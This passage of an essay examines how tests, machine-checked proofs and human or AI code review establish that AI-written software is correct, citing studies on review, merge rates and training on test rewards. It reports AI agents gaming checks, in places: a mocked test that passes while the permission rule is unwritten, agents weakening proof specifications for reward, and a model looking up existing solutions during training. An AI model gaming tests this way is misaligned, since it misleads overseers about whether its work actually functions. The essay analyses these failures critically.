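The choice of inputs still matters. With only 11 possible numbers, 97% of eight-number lists contain a repeat, so the test quickly catches a function that drops repeats. If the numbers came from a range of a billion, only about one list in 36 million would contain a repeat, and the faulty function would almost certainly pass.

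A rule can also expose a fault that nobody suspected. A tester could turn the list of permitted characters in Grosse's report into a rule and try it on all 16,384 two-character names from the basic ASCII set. The faulty username function accepts 67 names that end in a line break, all of which violate the rule. Even 10,000 names picked at random from that set would include about 41 of them, so the tester would find the fault without having to think of line breaks.

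The same test would report another 133 names because they contain an underscore, the permitted character missing from Grosse's list. The test can't show that the 67 names reveal a fault in the program while the 133 reveal a fault in the rule, so someone who knows Django's requirements has to make that distinction.

Rare faults are harder to find this way. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a method that combines generated tests with reasoning about the program's structure. The work it requires grows with the logarithm of the fault's rarity, so a fault a thousand times rarer takes a fixed amount of extra work rather than a thousand times as much.

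### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input. Suppose a sorting program starts with an empty list and inserts each number in its place. The empty list is in order. If the list so far is in order, and the program puts the next number after all smaller ones and before all larger ones, the longer list is also in order and contains the same numbers plus the new one. Repeating this step shows that, for an input of any length, the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input.

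In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the program, the rules and the argument in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI models well, because if they write an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and they try again.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts worked for years to prove that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires.

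Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, starting from their existing fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests and show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

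The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

For crashes, this comes close to making premise 1 true. But "doesn't crash" is a weak rule, like "is in order". A library that returned an empty result for every input would satisfy it, and so would the download function that returns `../secret.txt`. In at least one case Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

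### What a proof takes for granted

The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor, a less common design than the x86 processors in most PCs. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete x86 program. Both projects analyse the compiled program, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs. The proofs still require an accurate model of the machine.

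The software that runs a verified program or checks its proof can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean itself that made it display a bogus proof as checked. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) therefore recommends naming the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

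Tolmach and Klaus think two other gaps matter more now that AI models write proofs easily. One is the gap between the program and the model of it used in the proof. For example, someone might prove that Django's old pattern never accepts a trailing line break, using a model in which `$` matches only at the end of a text. The proof would be valid, but Python's `$` behaves differently, so the real function would still accept the name.

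AI models sometimes write formal descriptions that don't match the program they describe. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the one from the original paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. In the researchers' benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real programs.

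The other gap is between the formal specification and what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. An if-then statement is always true when its condition can't be met, so the false claim became provable.

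A specification for software can fail in the same way, for instance if it guarantees safety only under conditions that never arise. An AI agent rewarded for completed proofs has a reason to weaken the specification like this, which would be another form of test gaming. Checking that a statement compiles doesn't ensure that it expresses the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but expressed only 60.5% faithfully.

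### When the standard is easier to check than the program

All these methods check a program against a standard that somebody has to supply, whether an old program, a rule or a formal specification. They can bring premise 1 much closer to the truth, but only relative to that standard. They leave open premise 2, that the standard includes everything users need. They hardly affect premise 3, because programs that behave alike satisfy the same behavioural rules, however well or badly they are designed.

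The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that benchmarks should require proofs anyway. On a set of 20 tasks, it found that leading models' success rates were at least 75 percentage points lower for proofs than for tests. The newest model in that comparison was Claude Opus 4.7, and the later proofs for 123 libraries suggest that writing proofs will become less of an obstacle. The models also received the specifications rather than writing them. Kleppmann expects defining the specification to become the hard part once proofs are easy to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus write that this has already happened.

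That is still progress if the specification is much easier to check than the program. A reviewer can understand the two sorting rules in a minute, even if the sorting program has hundreds of lines. The no-crash rule is equally short and applies to almost any program. Comparing a new program with an old one works well when people have used the old one for years and want its behavior to stay the same.

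For other software, nobody has a short statement of what it should do. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Even a simple rule may be wrong for the people who use the program. For example, a programmer could prove that the shop's download page never shows anyone an invoice addressed to somebody else, but that rule would block the shop's accountant if she needs to see every invoice.

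## What review by people adds, and whether AI can take it over

A reviewer can question what a program is supposed to do, while a test only compares the program with an answer that somebody has already chosen. For example, before anyone proves that the shop's download page never shows a customer somebody else's invoice, a reviewer can ask how the accountant will get the invoices she needs. A reviewer can also ask whether a change should exist at all, whether it fits the rest of the design, whether its tests are meaningful, and who will repair it if it breaks next year.

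Human reviewers miss a lot too, AI agents produce changes faster than people can read them, and AI models can now review code in addition to writing it. These are reasons to question the conclusion, which many people draw, that a person must read every change before it is merged.

### A passing test that checks almost nothing

Suppose an AI agent adds the invoice rule to the shop's program, along with a test:

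```python
# shop.py
def may_view(user, invoice):
    return True   # placeholder

def download_invoice(user, invoice):
    if not may_view(user, invoice):
        return None
    return read_file(invoice)
```

```python
# test_shop.py
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_refuses_other_customers():
    with patch("shop.may_view", return_value=False):
        assert shop.download_invoice("ben", "invoice-1042.txt") is None
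```

The function `may_view` should decide who can see an invoice, but the agent never wrote the rule, so anyone can see any invoice. The test passes because `patch` temporarily replaces `may_view` with a stand-in that always returns `False`. The test also meets Django's requirement that a new test fail on the old code, because the old code has no `may_view` to replace and `patch` stops with an error.

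Anyone who reads the two files together can quickly spot the problem. Reviewers say they often see such tests. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and one complained that AI writes masses of tests that check nothing "while making coverage look perfect".

### What reviewers find

The view that review does a different job from testing goes back to a few older studies. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by groups of students. They defined a defect as anything the reviewers agreed was below standard. A *functional* defect can make the program fail when it runs. An *evolvability* defect makes the code harder to understand or change, or more prone to future errors.

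About 75% of the defects were evolvability defects, such as uninformative names, code that never runs, and functions in the wrong part of the program. Tests of behaviour can't find these, so review is one of the few checks on the design problems that premise 3 leaves out.

The programmers had already removed many functional faults by testing their code before the review, so the 75% doesn't mean that reviewers are bad at finding bugs. About a fifth of the 388 findings at the company were functional, which is roughly 80 faults that quick testing had missed. A missing blank line also counts as much as a crash in these percentages.

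*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from reviews with what they got. Of 873 programmers and testers, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects, and most of those concerned simple slips in logic, such as a forgotten special case. Five comments were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were the largest group, at 29%, followed by questions and answers about what a change did and why.

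Those questions help explain why reviews find few defects. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the change was the hardest part of a review, and that finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review. Reviewers who already knew the files found subtler problems, while those who didn't tended to comment on naming and style.

Later studies of open-source projects found much the same pattern. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review, and again about three-quarters improved maintainability. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments asked for an explanation, such as why the author had removed something.

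Tools can do some of this work. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* describes a study of seven open-source projects in which tools could have accurately detected 38% of the defects that reviewers found.

### What reviewers miss

Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who commented on formatting but overlooked security problems in the same code. Reviewers also disagree with one another; some maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

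People also tire when they review code. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites a 2010 book's estimate that a person finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of review each day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. At one hour a day, that is about 300 lines. Claude wrote Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days, and one person reviewing them at that rate would need about 2,600 working days, or more than ten years.

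### More pull requests than people can read

Few projects face anything that extreme, but the imbalance is widespread. Shen and colleagues cite an industry report on more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. They also mention a developer who used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one.

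In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of reviewers reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures may be too high for programmers in general, because the researchers recruited partly from projects known to receive pull requests from AI agents, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

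Project records support the same conclusion. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 294 widely used projects, the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% lower than a forecast based on earlier years. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, because it treats every departure from the forecast as an effect of that year.

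Afroz and colleagues also describe how the project behind curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. It did so because AI-generated submissions had cut the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

Maintainers call low-value AI contributions "slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked with this word or a similar one. They found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers merged few of these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of them.

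Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests labelled as bad, and two of those repositories accounted for over 40% of the total. This count is a minimum, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. Still, it suggests that the problem is most severe in a small number of projects.

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, responded in February 2026 with settings that let a project restrict who can open pull requests, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026). These limits save reviewers' time, but Afroz and colleagues warn that they also shut out newcomers, whom projects need as future maintainers.

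### How AI-written pull requests fare

Most AI-written pull requests are of reasonable quality, and projects merge many of them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests written with agents to 567 written by people. Projects merged 83.8% of those written with agents and 91.0% of those written by people. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) used a larger dataset and found wide differences between agents.

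| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |

The table doesn't rank the agents by skill, because they worked on different tasks and projects. Users may also differ in whether they check an agent's work before or only after opening a pull request.

Whether a project accepts an agent's change also depends on the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects were most likely to merge agents' changes to documentation and build settings, and least likely to merge their bug fixes and performance work. SWE-bench consists of bug fixes, so it tests agents on one of the kinds of work that projects least often accept from them.

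All these merge rates are higher than the rate of about 40% at which maintainers accepted test-passing AI patches from SWE-bench. In a real project, the author can revise the patch, and the person who asked an agent for a change may be the one who merges it. A merge may also involve little scrutiny. In projects that receive both kinds of pull request, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments differed, though, and a quarter of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to the agent.

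A rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and traced only 36% to a visible failure by the agent. Another 31% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, and the rest had no recorded reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists duplicates and reviewers who never came back among the common causes of rejection. Merge rates therefore measure how well a contribution suits a project at a given time, which depends only partly on the quality of its code.

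Reviewers treat AI-written code more cautiously than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked people how likely they were to accept changes without further explanation if all the automatic tests passed. For small clean-ups, 86% were likely to accept a human's change and 74% an AI's. For restructured code that should behave as before, the figures were 52% and 20%. For security-sensitive code, they were only 8% and 5%. The questions about AI always came second and had slightly different wording, which may have widened the gaps.

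### AI reviewers in real projects

Many projects already use AI reviewers. Zhong and colleagues compared AI reviewers' comments with people's and found that more than 95% of the AI comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. The AI reviewers seldom referred to how the rest of the project did things or asked why the author had made a change.

Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. But AI reviewers made far more suggestions, so programmers adopted about 14,500 from each group and had to dismiss about 73,000 others from AI. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

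The difference in adoption probably overstates the difference in quality, since contributors have a good reason to follow suggestions from the person who decides whether to merge their code. The data also end in November 2025, before the current models were released.

AI reviewers may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. In 94% of the conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, it was reviewing its own code.

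### 810 reviews by three Claude models

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested whether newer AI reviewers could catch faults that ordinary tests had missed. They used 90 AI-written Django patches that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. By the stricter SWE-ABS tests, with some corrections, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

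The reviewer received the issue, the project's code and the patch. It could run the code and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models judge design.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
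|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. More effort helped all three models, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. The researchers planned and publicly registered the Opus tests in advance, but treated the Sonnet and Haiku results as exploratory.

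A review that costs a few cents can be worthwhile even when the reviewer is this unreliable. Judged by the SWE-ABS tests, about 83% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark are correct. If Opus at high effort reviewed them all, 91% of those it accepted would be correct.

The models often identified a problem and accepted the patch anyway. In 163 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model named a specific functional concern, and in 111 it described the defect that made the patch count as wrong. Across all 495 reviews of wrong patches, the models identified that defect 52% of the time, but both identified it and rejected the patch only 29% of the time.

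Some of these acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the wrong patches the stricter tests may have demanded more than the issue did. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32, but only 8 of the other 23. It accepted one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement of the issue. The 45% therefore probably overstates how often Opus made a clear mistake, though six patches are too few for a better estimate.

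Familiarity with the project didn't seem to help. Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory when given only the text of the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it remembered the whole fix and 31% when it remembered only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it knew, or the issues it remembered may have been harder to review.

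Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI model review each code change, and one of them develops it. They had an interest in showing that AI review works, but reported that no setting was a strong safeguard. The study is also weaker because Claude models judged what each review had said and whether each issue required the tested behaviour, and nobody checked those judgements. Most importantly, no human reviewed the same patches, so the study doesn't directly compare AI review with human review.

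### Do people catch more?

The argument that human review remains necessary can be set out like this:

- Tests miss faults and needs that matter.
- Human reviewers find some of them.
- People catch more of them than AI reviewers do.
- Somebody must decide what is wanted, and the decision belongs to the people who own or use the software.
- Somebody must answer for the code after the merge.
- Therefore, a person should review every change.

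There is good evidence that tests miss important faults and that reviewers find some of them. The evidence that people catch more than AI is much weaker. The adoption rates favour people, but they come from older models and partly reflect who has the power to merge. Shen and colleagues show that recent models accept many doubtful patches, but they don't show that people would do better, and a maintainer with fifty pull requests waiting might do worse.

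This is also the claim that progress in AI is most likely to weaken. Models don't tire after an hour, and an extra review costs cents. Overnight, Hacktron's AI bug-finder found serious flaws in vinext that thousands of tests had missed. To find out who catches more, researchers could plant faults in private code that no model has seen and give the same patches to maintainers and AI reviewers. If the AI reviewers found nearly everything the maintainers did, with no more false alarms, people would no longer need to read code just to look for bugs.

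People are still useful, however, if they catch faults that the AI reviewers miss, even if they don't catch more faults overall. Different AI reviewers can also complement each other. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but together they rejected 34. If the faults that only people find become rare enough, a project will do better to spend its maintainers' time on other work.

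### Who decides what is wanted?

The claim that somebody must decide what the software should do doesn't depend on how many bugs anyone catches. The shop's owner decides whether its accountant should see every invoice. A better model might guess that decision correctly almost every time, but the owner would still be entitled to decide otherwise.

An advocate of AI review can argue that owners often delegate such decisions to employees and could delegate them to a model too. That is reasonable for small matters, such as whether Django's pattern should start with `^` or `\A`. For larger matters, the owner still has to choose what to delegate and live with the result. A person therefore still makes a decision, but makes it earlier and for many changes at once.

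This claim therefore shows only that people must make certain decisions, which they can often do without reading the code. Django's volunteers decide whether to accept a ticket before anyone reviews a patch, and a shop owner can decide the rule about invoices without knowing Python.

Many decisions come to light only once the code exists. Somebody has to notice that a repaired username check would reject an old account called "joe" plus a line break, and then ask what to do about it. AI reviewers may be better at raising such questions than at settling them. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the models rejected the patch in 41% of their reviews of wrong patches, and either rejected it or raised a specific concern in 74%. A project could therefore show a person more of the wrong patches by sending them those with specific concerns as well as those rejected. The study doesn't report how often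 the models raised concerns about correct patches, so the extra work for that person could be large.

### Who answers for the code?

Many projects already require a person to take responsibility for AI-assisted code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a human to be involved. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code if a person signs off on it and takes legal responsibility. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey, 42% of reviewers wanted evidence, before reviewing an AI-written change, that a known person would maintain it.

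Better models don't remove this need, since somebody still has to deal with users when the software fails. But a signature adds little if the signer hasn't understood the change, and human contributors also disappear after a merge. A company that runs its own software can take responsibility for an agent's work without having an employee read each line, if it can detect and reverse failures. A volunteer project that receives code from a stranger can't count on anyone to deal with later problems unless a maintainer takes responsibility for the code.

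The conclusion that a person should review every change is therefore too strong. When a patch only restructures code, the intended behaviour is already settled, and comparing it with the old version and having an AI review it may soon be enough. Rahman and colleagues found that trust fell most for this kind of change when AI was the author. But a person needs to decide on even a one-line change to who can read an invoice, however good the AI reviewer is.

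## What passing tests shows about skill, and what training on tests teaches

Premise 4 is that whoever reliably writes good programs has programming expertise. A model can recite a known repair, as Gemini 3 Flash did. But AI systems now keep solving new problems at the IOI, which can't be done by reciting, so an author who does this clearly has some skill. The premise fails only if expertise also includes abilities that don't reliably accompany that skill.

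### What expert programmers know

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that because programs have to change as demands on them change, the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and producing the program comes second. He took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, as *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary* explains. In this sense, people who have a theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

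Django's username pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, shows why such knowledge matters. The `^` keeps out names that start with a line break only because Django leaves Python's multi-line option off. With the option on, `^` also matches just after a line break. The programmer who wrote the patch worked out that `^` was safe, but the pattern doesn't record why. A later programmer who turned the option on would let those names in, and Django's tests would still pass.

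Naur blamed the decay of programs on changes by people who lack the theory. He also thought nobody could write the theory down in full. Part of it is seeing that a new demand resembles one the program already meets. He held that people cannot reduce such similarities to criteria, just as they cannot reduce the likeness between two faces or tunes to criteria.

Naur's paper is an argument about programming, whereas Li, Ko and Zhu (2015), in *What Makes A Great Software Engineer?*, collected the opinions of working engineers. They contacted 152 experienced engineers at Microsoft, chosen at random from each division and level of seniority, and interviewed 59. They asked each to describe a great engineer they had worked with, and identified 53 attributes from the answers. Of these, 18 concern personality, such as being curious, systematic or open to new information. The rest concern how engineers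 make decisions, treat teammates and build software.

Li's doctoral thesis, *What Makes a Great Software Engineer* (2016), added a survey of 1,926 more Microsoft engineers and reduced the list to five main aspects. The table adds Naur's requirement and compares all six with what a test suite can check.

| Part of expertise | What a test suite can observe |
|---|---|
| Writing good code | Its behaviour and speed on the tested inputs |
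| Allowing for future values and costs | Nothing until somebody makes the later change |
| Making informed decisions | Some results of the decision, but not the alternatives or the reasons |
| Not making other people's jobs harder | Whether the change breaks their existing tests |
| Learning continuously | Nothing from one attempt, though scores may rise over the years |
| Being able to explain and justify the code | Nothing |

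These are opinions from a single company, and the interviews don't show that curious engineers write better software. But a definition of expertise that left out most of this table would be hard to defend.

A defender of premise 4 can accept the whole table and still argue that an examiner of programmers, like a driving examiner, doesn't need to observe every part of a skill. If people who write correct programs also tend to make good decisions and explain their code well, a test score is evidence of all three. Hiring researchers have studied a question close to whether these abilities go together in people.

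### Test scores and job performance

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. One method is the work-sample test, in which applicants do a small piece of the job. In *How coding tests are linked to job performance*, Alva Labs, which sells such tests, cites the paper's estimate of a 0.33 correlation between work-sample tests and job performance.

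That makes test scores a useful but modest guide to job performance. If both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate covers all occupations, so the figure for programmers could be higher or lower. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may predict performance best.

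Longer tests can measure programming skill itself quite well. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days. They analysed the results with the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on the same scale. In its simplest form, a person of skill *s* solves a task of difficulty *d* with this probability:

P(solves) = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *s*))

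In the model, a programmer whose skill equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose skill is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. The model fitted the developers' results satisfactorily, and their scores correlated with outside variables as theory predicted. So a good set of tasks can measure something stable about a programmer, though few employers can test applicants for two days.

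Scores in a timed, observed interview also depend on stress and practice. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, cites experiments in which observation raised stress and lowered performance. In a randomised trial with 48 computer science students, being watched cut performance by more than half. Candidates practise for interviews, which can raise their scores without making them better at the job. Romaniuk examined 945 practice questions and found that most test knowledge with a plausible use in an ordinary project, but still argues that getting hired has become a separate skill that candidates must learn.

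Researchers have studied contest results less. In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) tried to use people's activity on Codeforces to predict what level of software job they could get. Even an accurate prediction would show only who gets hired, and some employers hire people partly because of their contest results.

### Contest winners at Google

The best-known evidence against contests as a measure of programming skill is a remark by Peter Norvig, who was Google's director of research. In a talk called *How Computers Learn*, he said that Google had applied machine learning to its hiring data and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that winners were used to finishing fast, while people who went slowly and made sure things were right did better on the job. Bloggers have since repeated the remark, sometimes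 as advice not to hire competitive programmers.

Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, traced the claim to a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees predicted good performance (*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, 2017). The feature with the negative score was taking part in contests, so someone who had won the TopCoder Open, a leading international contest, got the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional round.

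The score was also hard to interpret because the model's features overlapped. Furrow gives an example from a system that predicted clicks on advertisements. One feature, a German user seeing an advertisement with a German word in it, might raise the prediction by 20%. Another feature, the user and the advertiser both being in Germany, might then lower it by 10%, only because the first had already raised it. Someone who saw only the −10% would conclude that Germans avoid German advertisers. Furrow warns that part of his account of how Google received the study is hearsay.

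Norvig later withdrew the claim, writing in an online discussion that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data.

So there may never have been a negative correlation to explain. But an employer that looks only at its own staff could easily find one, even if contest skill doesn't harm job performance. *Berksons paradox* (2015) illustrates this with a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and job performance, and accepts those whose two scores add up to at least 150. Suppose the scores are unrelated and every combination is equally common. The table shows who gets in.

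| Contest score | Job scores of those accepted | Average job score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 to 100 | 95 |
| 80 | 70 to 100 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 to 100 | 75 |

The correlation between contest scores and job scores is zero among all applicants but −0.5 among those accepted, because a weak contestant needs an excellent job score to get in, while a perfect contestant needs only a mediocre one.

The effect can even make a real advantage look like a disadvantage. Bernhardsson (2015), in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, simulated applicants among whom those with more contest skill tended to perform slightly better on the job. The correlation among staff was still positive, at almost 0.2, when the simulated employer hired purely on job performance, but it turned negative when the employer gave contest skill too much weight. Since every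 measure of an applicant is imprecise, Bernhardsson recommends giving some positive weight to any that correlates with good work.

Furrow thinks Google did overweight contests at the time, and offers himself as an example. Google took him on as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good finish in Code Jam and no experience. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes Norvig describing a similar pattern in a book of interviews. Among people Google had hired, the worst possible score on one of their interviews was a good indicator of later success. Anyone hired despite such a score must have impressed Google in some other way.

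Premise 4, then, tends to hold for people. A high score on well-chosen tasks is good evidence that someone can code, but weaker evidence of how well they will do the rest of the job.

Even this tendency is riskier to assume in AI. People who get good at solving programming problems usually learn other parts of the job too, from colleagues, reviewers and their own old code. A model that solves such problems well may not have those other skills. For example, Cognition's SWE-2 scored 2.4 points higher than Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 but 4.7 points lower on version 2.0, which requires more thoroughness and larger changes. A model's abilities depend on how its developers trained it, and much of that training now uses tests.

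### Reinforcement learning from test results

Language models first learn to write code by predicting text that people wrote. Developers can then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. With tests as the reward, one round goes like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as an issue and the project's code.
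2. The model makes several separate attempts. Because it chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differ.
3. The training program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
4. It compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable.

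A common version of the method, called GRPO, measures the comparison in step 4 as an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the username repair, and the tests cover only the first of the two checks.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs both checks, with one shared pattern | 1 | +0.58 |
| Repairs both checks separately | 1 | +0.58 |
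| Repairs only the first check | 1 | +0.58 |
| Changes the wrong line | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the model less likely to change the wrong line, an error the tests can detect. Training rewards the other three attempts equally, although a maintainer would reject one of them.

Rewarding good and bad habits equally can still change the balance between them. Suppose a model repairs only the first check in 60% of attempts, repairs both in 20% and fails in 20%. In a simplified calculation with one adjustable score for each kind of attempt, a single update can raise the partial repair to 64% and slightly lower the full repair, to 19.7%. Both repairs always pass the tests, but the model makes the partial one three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as much. In a real model, one adjustment affects many kinds of attempt at once, so the outcome is harder to predict, but the tests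 still don't favour the full repair.

Training on tests strengthens some abilities that the tests don't check directly. A model that reads the surrounding code, reproduces the fault and tries out its repair will pass more often, so training encourages those habits. It also encourages bad habits that help the model pass. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed how a model behaved during its attempts at training tasks. The model retrieved an existing solution in 4% of attempts and passed 72% of those, compared with 60% of attempts overall. Without countermeasures, training on these results would teach the model to look up answers.

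Everything about the code that the tests don't check depends on other training or on chance. A model can learn to avoid duplication, for example, from well-written human code or from rewards for quality. If it learns from neither, its design habits will be whichever ones happened to appear in its passing attempts.

### Models that make their own exercises

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks with tests, which people have to write or collect. In self-play, the model sets its own tasks instead. AlphaZero, a famous example, started with only the rules of Go and chess and learned to play both better than any human by playing against itself.

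In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to software repair by giving one model two roles. As the bug-writer, the model receives a working project without instructions for running its tests. It works out how to run them, then damages the code by deleting parts or undoing old changes. It also weakens the tests so they no longer catch the damage, and writes scripts that run the tests and read the results.

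Automatic checks then confirm that the bug makes tests fail, that the weakened tests pass despite it, and that every damaged file contributes to it. As the solver, the model receives the damaged code and, in place of a written issue, the tests that the bug-writer removed or weakened. The solver's reward is +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise.

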